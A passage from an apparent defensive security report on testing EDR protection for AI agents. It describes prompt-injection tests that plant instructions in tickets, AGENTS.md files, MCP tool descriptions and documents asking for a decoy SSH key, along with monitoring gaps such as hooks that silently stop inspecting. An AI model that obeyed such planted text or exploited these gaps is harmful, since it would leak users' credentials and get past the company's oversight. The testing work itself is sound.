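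For most companies, the best compromise is probably to keep records of actions for a long time and prompts for a short time. If Uber kept prompts and model output for 30 days, the archive would hold that content for about 300,000 sessions instead of 4 million. The company could keep the full record longer for sessions that set off an alert. An automated detector could still check every session, but analysts would open only the flagged ones, and the system would log each time they did. Automated checking still counts as processing personal data, so the legal duties would remain.

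This would hinder investigations that start late. If someone discovered a planted instruction file after two months, the company would know which commands the agent had run but would no longer have the requests that led to them.

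## Testing the protection before relying on it

In a comment under *Configure AI agent runtime protection preview with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, an administrator reported turning on runtime protection, entering Microsoft's own test prompt and getting no alert. The guide shows a test prompt being blocked as expected, and nobody in the thread explained the difference. A company could go months without noticing such a failure, because a broken detector and a working one with nothing to detect both produce no alerts.

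### Which agents the product covers

The cheapest test is a table of the agents in use against what the product can do for each. For a company with Defender, the documentation from late 2026 suggests these entries:

| Agent in use | Discover | Record | Inspect text | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Yes | Commands and file changes | Yes, through hooks | Yes, in block mode |
| ChatGPT Desktop, Chat mode | Check the current list | Mostly connections | Yes, after separate setup | Yes, in block mode |
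| Codex and Cursor | Check the current list | Commands and file changes | No | Only what ordinary rules stop |
| Home-made Python agent | Only with an extra rule | Commands, under Python's name | No | Only what ordinary rules stop |
| Agent inside WSL 2 | Test it | Little, without a sensor inside | Test it | Test it |

Agents that run in Microsoft's cloud need a separate table because they are protected through a different path. Trent, who writes about Microsoft security, notes that this path does not cover cloud agents that rely on unsupported tools.

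To check the table's entries, a tester starts each agent on a spare laptop and has it read a file, run a command and fetch a web page. The table fails the check if it omits an agent that employees use, or if any of the three actions leaves no record where the table lists one.

Seeing the product's processes start doesn't prove that it would detect anything, as pisinger warns after watching Defender's scanner start on a machine with Copilot and Claude. In the Copilot CLI configuration pisinger shows, each of five hooks runs the scanner only if its file is present. If a bad update removed the file, the hooks would do nothing, and the agent would probably continue without inspection.

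The table also goes out of date quickly. In June Microsoft listed two agents for runtime protection, and by late November the list had ten. A company should repeat the check after every major update to an agent or the sensor.

### Planting harmless instructions

The next test is whether the protection reacts when an agent reads an instruction that its user didn't give. The tester should plant text that asks for something visible and harmless, such as fetching a numbered page from a server the company owns. If each planted passage uses a different page number, a request to the server shows which passage the agent followed. The tester should use a test account and a decoy SSH key that grants no access.

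| Where the tester plants it | What should react | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| A web page or ticket that the agent has to summarise | The text scan, after the tool call | The server receives the request and no alert appears |
| An AGENTS.md file in Downloads | An alarm when the file arrives | The first record is the agent's own action |
| A tool description on a test MCP server | The text scan or the session review | No log contains the description |
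| A document that asks for the decoy key | The container or the sequence rule | The agent reads the key and nobody hears of it |

Microsoft's test prompt can't replace these cases. The user types it, so it tests only the first of Defender's three inspection points. It also contains a long fixed identifier, so an alert may show only that Defender matched its own test string.

This test is harder to run on a model that usually ignores planted instructions. When the agent ignores the planted passage, the attempt tests only the model, not the rules that are supposed to catch a redirected agent. At the 0.43% attack success rate that Anthropic measured for Claude Mythos Preview, a tester would need about 6,700 attempts to see the agent obey 29 times. At the 17.8% rate for Claude Opus 4.6, the tester would need about 160.

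The tester can avoid this problem by replacing the model with a small server that returns a fixed series of tool calls, whatever the user typed. The agent program carries out and logs these calls as it would for a redirected model, so the tester can reproduce a redirected agent's behavior on demand. This tests the sensor, the rules and the container, while the planted passages test the model and the text scan.

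With a real model, a single pass or failure is weak evidence. The submission *Agent Security RFI* points out that agents' vulnerabilities are harder to reproduce than those of ordinary software, and that fixes are harder to confirm. The tester should run each case several times, and again after any claimed fix.

### Replaying ordinary work

To count false alarms, the company needs sessions in which nothing is wrong. It can collect real requests from employees who agree to take part, replay them in test accounts, and count the sessions that set off an alert. The sample should include harmless work that could look like an attack, such as logging in to a new server, installing Python, testing a page behind a login, and summarising a ticket in which the security team has quoted a real injection.

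Testing only on simple tasks would make the detector look better than it is. Complicated sessions caused most of the false alarms that Li and colleagues reported, and a tester short of time would leave those sessions out.

The protection fails this test if reviewing the alerts at full scale would take more hours than the analysts have. It also fails if blocking stops people from finishing their work, even if there are few alerts. The tester should therefore record whether each task was completed and whether it triggered an alert.

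The pilot in audit mode that Microsoft recommends is a less demanding test that uses live work. Somebody has to read every alert, because a live session might contain a real attack.

### A timed response exercise

The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises in which testers from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gained control of the whole Windows domain at both organisations. Only one security team detected and contained the first intrusion. A redirected agent gives a security team less to notice than these conventional attacks did.

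The ticket case makes a good exercise if the analysts don't know when it will happen:

1. A tester puts a ticket with a planted passage in the tracker and a decoy key on a laptop.
2. An employee who is in on the exercise asks the agent for a summary. The scripted server makes sure that the agent reads the key and contacts the test address.
3. The clock starts when the agent opens the key. The tester notes when the alert appears, when an analyst opens it, and when the agent stops.
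4. The clock keeps running until someone has removed the key from a test server, quarantined the ticket and searched for other agents that read it.
5. The next day, a second employee asks for a summary of the same ticket.

If the agent stops only after it has sent the key, the company can't rely on detection to prevent this theft and needs a control that blocks it. The theft that Field Effect investigated took less than two minutes, so under two minutes is a fair target for the first three times. If the second employee's agent also reads the key, the team has fixed the first laptop without removing the cause.

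*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) describes a useful way to score such an exercise. SE Labs, a British testing firm, distinguishes between products that identified an attack, products that interrupted it before serious harm, and products that raised an alert while the attacker carried on.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share p of harmless sessions. The chance that it flags none of n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

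(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The same reasoning works for missed attacks:

| To show with 95% confidence | With no errors | With one error |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in under 1% of harmless sessions | 299 sessions | 473 sessions |
| False alarms in under 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,750 |
| At least 90% of attacks caught | 29 attacks | 46 attacks |
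| At least 99% of attacks caught | 299 attacks | 473 attacks |

The ADR Detector raised no false alerts on 260 harmless tasks, but its true false-alert rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. At 10,000 sessions a day, that rate would produce about 115 false alerts daily if the test tasks resembled real ones. Li and colleagues write that they didn't design their benchmark to match how often each kind of incident occurs in production. The detector also caught 38 out of 38 attacks on AgentDojo, which supports a detection rate of at least 92% for attacks like those.

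A pilot of the size Microsoft suggests is moderately useful. If 20 laptops each ran ten sessions a day for ten working days without a false alarm, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate would be 3/2,000, or 0.15%. At Uber's volume, that could still mean up to 15 false alerts a day. In the earlier example with one attack a day, half of the alerts would be real only if the detector flagged no more than one harmless session in 15,000. Showing that would take 45,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm. Uber would reach that number in under five days, but a company with 200 sessions a day would need most of a year.

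#### Why an attacker spoils the arithmetic

These figures assume that the cases are independent and represent what the detector will face. Twenty-nine rewordings of one planted passage are much closer to one case than to 29. Two thousand sessions from the same 20 developers also overlap a good deal, so the real uncertainty is larger than the 0.15% figure reflects.

For false alarms, the assumptions can be met at least roughly, because employees aren't trying to set off the detector. But attackers don't pick attacks at random. Suppose a detector misses one kind of attack in a hundred. A tester who draws 29 kinds at random has a 75% chance of never drawing that kind and reporting a perfect score. An attacker who finds it can use it every time, which reduces the detection rate against that attacker to zero.

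Public contests come closer to this situation. NIST, the US standards institute, worked with the organiser, Gray Swan, and others to analyse one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Few companies can afford anything similar, but they can give one or two skilled testers a week to get past the detector and record how many hours the first success took. That time is more informative than the percentage of attacks caught from a fixed list, and the company can compare it from year to year.

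### Who should supply the protection

Sellers of EDR argue that they should monitor AI agents because they already have software on the device. CrowdStrike's *AIDR* (2026) says the company's sensor is on hundreds of millions of endpoints, and promises to link an agent's prompts to the process tree in a single graph so that an analyst can trace a bad skill to every file it touched. Corde of SentinelOne told Alspach that network gateways miss what an agent does to the file system, and that only a company with permanent software on the device can connect a prompt to its effects. Microsoft similarly argues for handling agents in the platform that defenders already use for endpoints, identities and cloud services.

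The argument is strong because matching the session log to system events requires both records. Corde weakens it by describing Claude on a laptop as a virtual machine with the model more or less embedded in it. The model runs on Anthropic's servers, and a gateway can record the traffic between them and the laptop.

All of these companies want to sell existing customers another product, and some of what they describe was unfinished. In July, CrowdStrike's endpoint capability was "pre-beta", with release planned for the following quarter. Palo Alto Networks announced Cortex XDR One, which covers agents and ordinary programs with one sensor, on 19 October. Frontier's *Palo Alto Networks Unveils Cortex XDR One* (2026) found no price or precise release date, and treats the product's effectiveness as a vendor's claim. Miller's *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* (2026) said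 in June that Defender protected a "narrow but important range" of agents, and that a company with another EDR product couldn't use the new features.

That last limit is the best argument for a separate product. In *Agentic Endpoint Security*, Wermuth argues that a company with several kinds of EDR shouldn't have to change platforms to find out what its developers' machines are running. He adds that each AI company's reports cover only its own agent, and that a separate tool can stop a bad package before an agent installs it. Wermuth's employer, Safety, sells such a tool. He also claims that installing it through device management covers machines the company has forgotten about, but that is true only if someone enrolled those machines first.

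Separate products needn't be expensive. *AI agents can now face an explicit security verdict before acting* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a free Mac tool from the security company Bitdefender that blocks malicious actions by agents. But a second product adds another program that can read prompts and another console for analysts to check.

Operating system makers and agent makers can each add protections that others can't. Windows can block an agent from opening a file whatever the model decides, and only the agent's maker can build in the hooks that Defender needs to inspect Claude Code. But both benefit from wide use of agents, which frequent refusals would slow down, and they would be judging their own products. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, welcomed voluntary guidelines in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026). Microsoft is on every side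 of this dispute because it sells an operating system (Windows), an agent (Copilot) and security software (Defender).

Limits belong in the operating system, hooks belong in the agent, and the EDR sensor is the natural place to join the records. A separate product makes the most sense where the coverage table has gaps that the company's EDR vendor won't fill soon.

### Independent tests and standards

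As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published independent comparison of how well endpoint products detect a redirected agent. The established tests cover something else:

| Test | What it covers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations | Conventional intrusions, without a ranking | 11 vendors in 2025, down from 30 in 2023 |
| SE Labs' PIVOT | Known attack groups' methods, followed from start to finish | Results due in January 2027 |
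| AV-Comparatives' EDR test | A 14-step attack, plus a check on how much noise accompanies the alerts | 2026 round complete |

Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks, three of the four EDR vendors in the dispute, withdrew from MITRE's 2025 round, while MITRE lists the fourth, CrowdStrike, as a participant. A MITRE executive conceded to Poireault's publication that the organisers may have made that year's test too hard. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks have joined PIVOT. The signal-to-noise check in AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation 2026* (2026) is the closest of these to addressing agents' false alarms, though its announcement doesn't mention agents.

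AI security products have been tested too, but most of the tests cover filters around a model. F5 had the testing firm SecureIQLab try 19,679 attack cases on F5's filter. The test covered only one product, so it can't show whether a rival would have done better, and F5 itself chose to publish it.

Standards bodies have made more progress on test methods than on results. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose guidance testing firms use, adopted its first guidelines for testing agent security products on 2 September, according to AMTSO's *Documents*. The June draft, *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), defines a product broadly enough to include a gateway, which should let testers compare quite different designs on the same attacks.

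NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February, which covers testing and assurance, according to the law firm Pillsbury. ExecutiveGov reported at the launch that guidance would follow in the coming months. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, has a Top 10 for agents. The consultancy Milliman used it to organise an attack exercise on an agent it had built, and found that a well-intentioned guardrail could fail. Such a list helps testers remember the kinds of attack to try, but it doesn't define what counts as passing. The Center for Internet Security has also extended its widely used security controls to agents and MCP, according to Resilient Cyber.

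In *The times, they are a-changing*, Liles (2026) proposes replacing occasional tests with continuous independent ones because agents and attacks change so fast. He works for Cisco, which sells security products, and acknowledges that researchers still have to establish what works and what it would cost. A buyer can already ask a vendor for a test that follows AMTSO's guidelines and states how many harmless sessions it included. If the test produced no false alarms, the buyer needs that number to work out how high the false alarm rate could still be.
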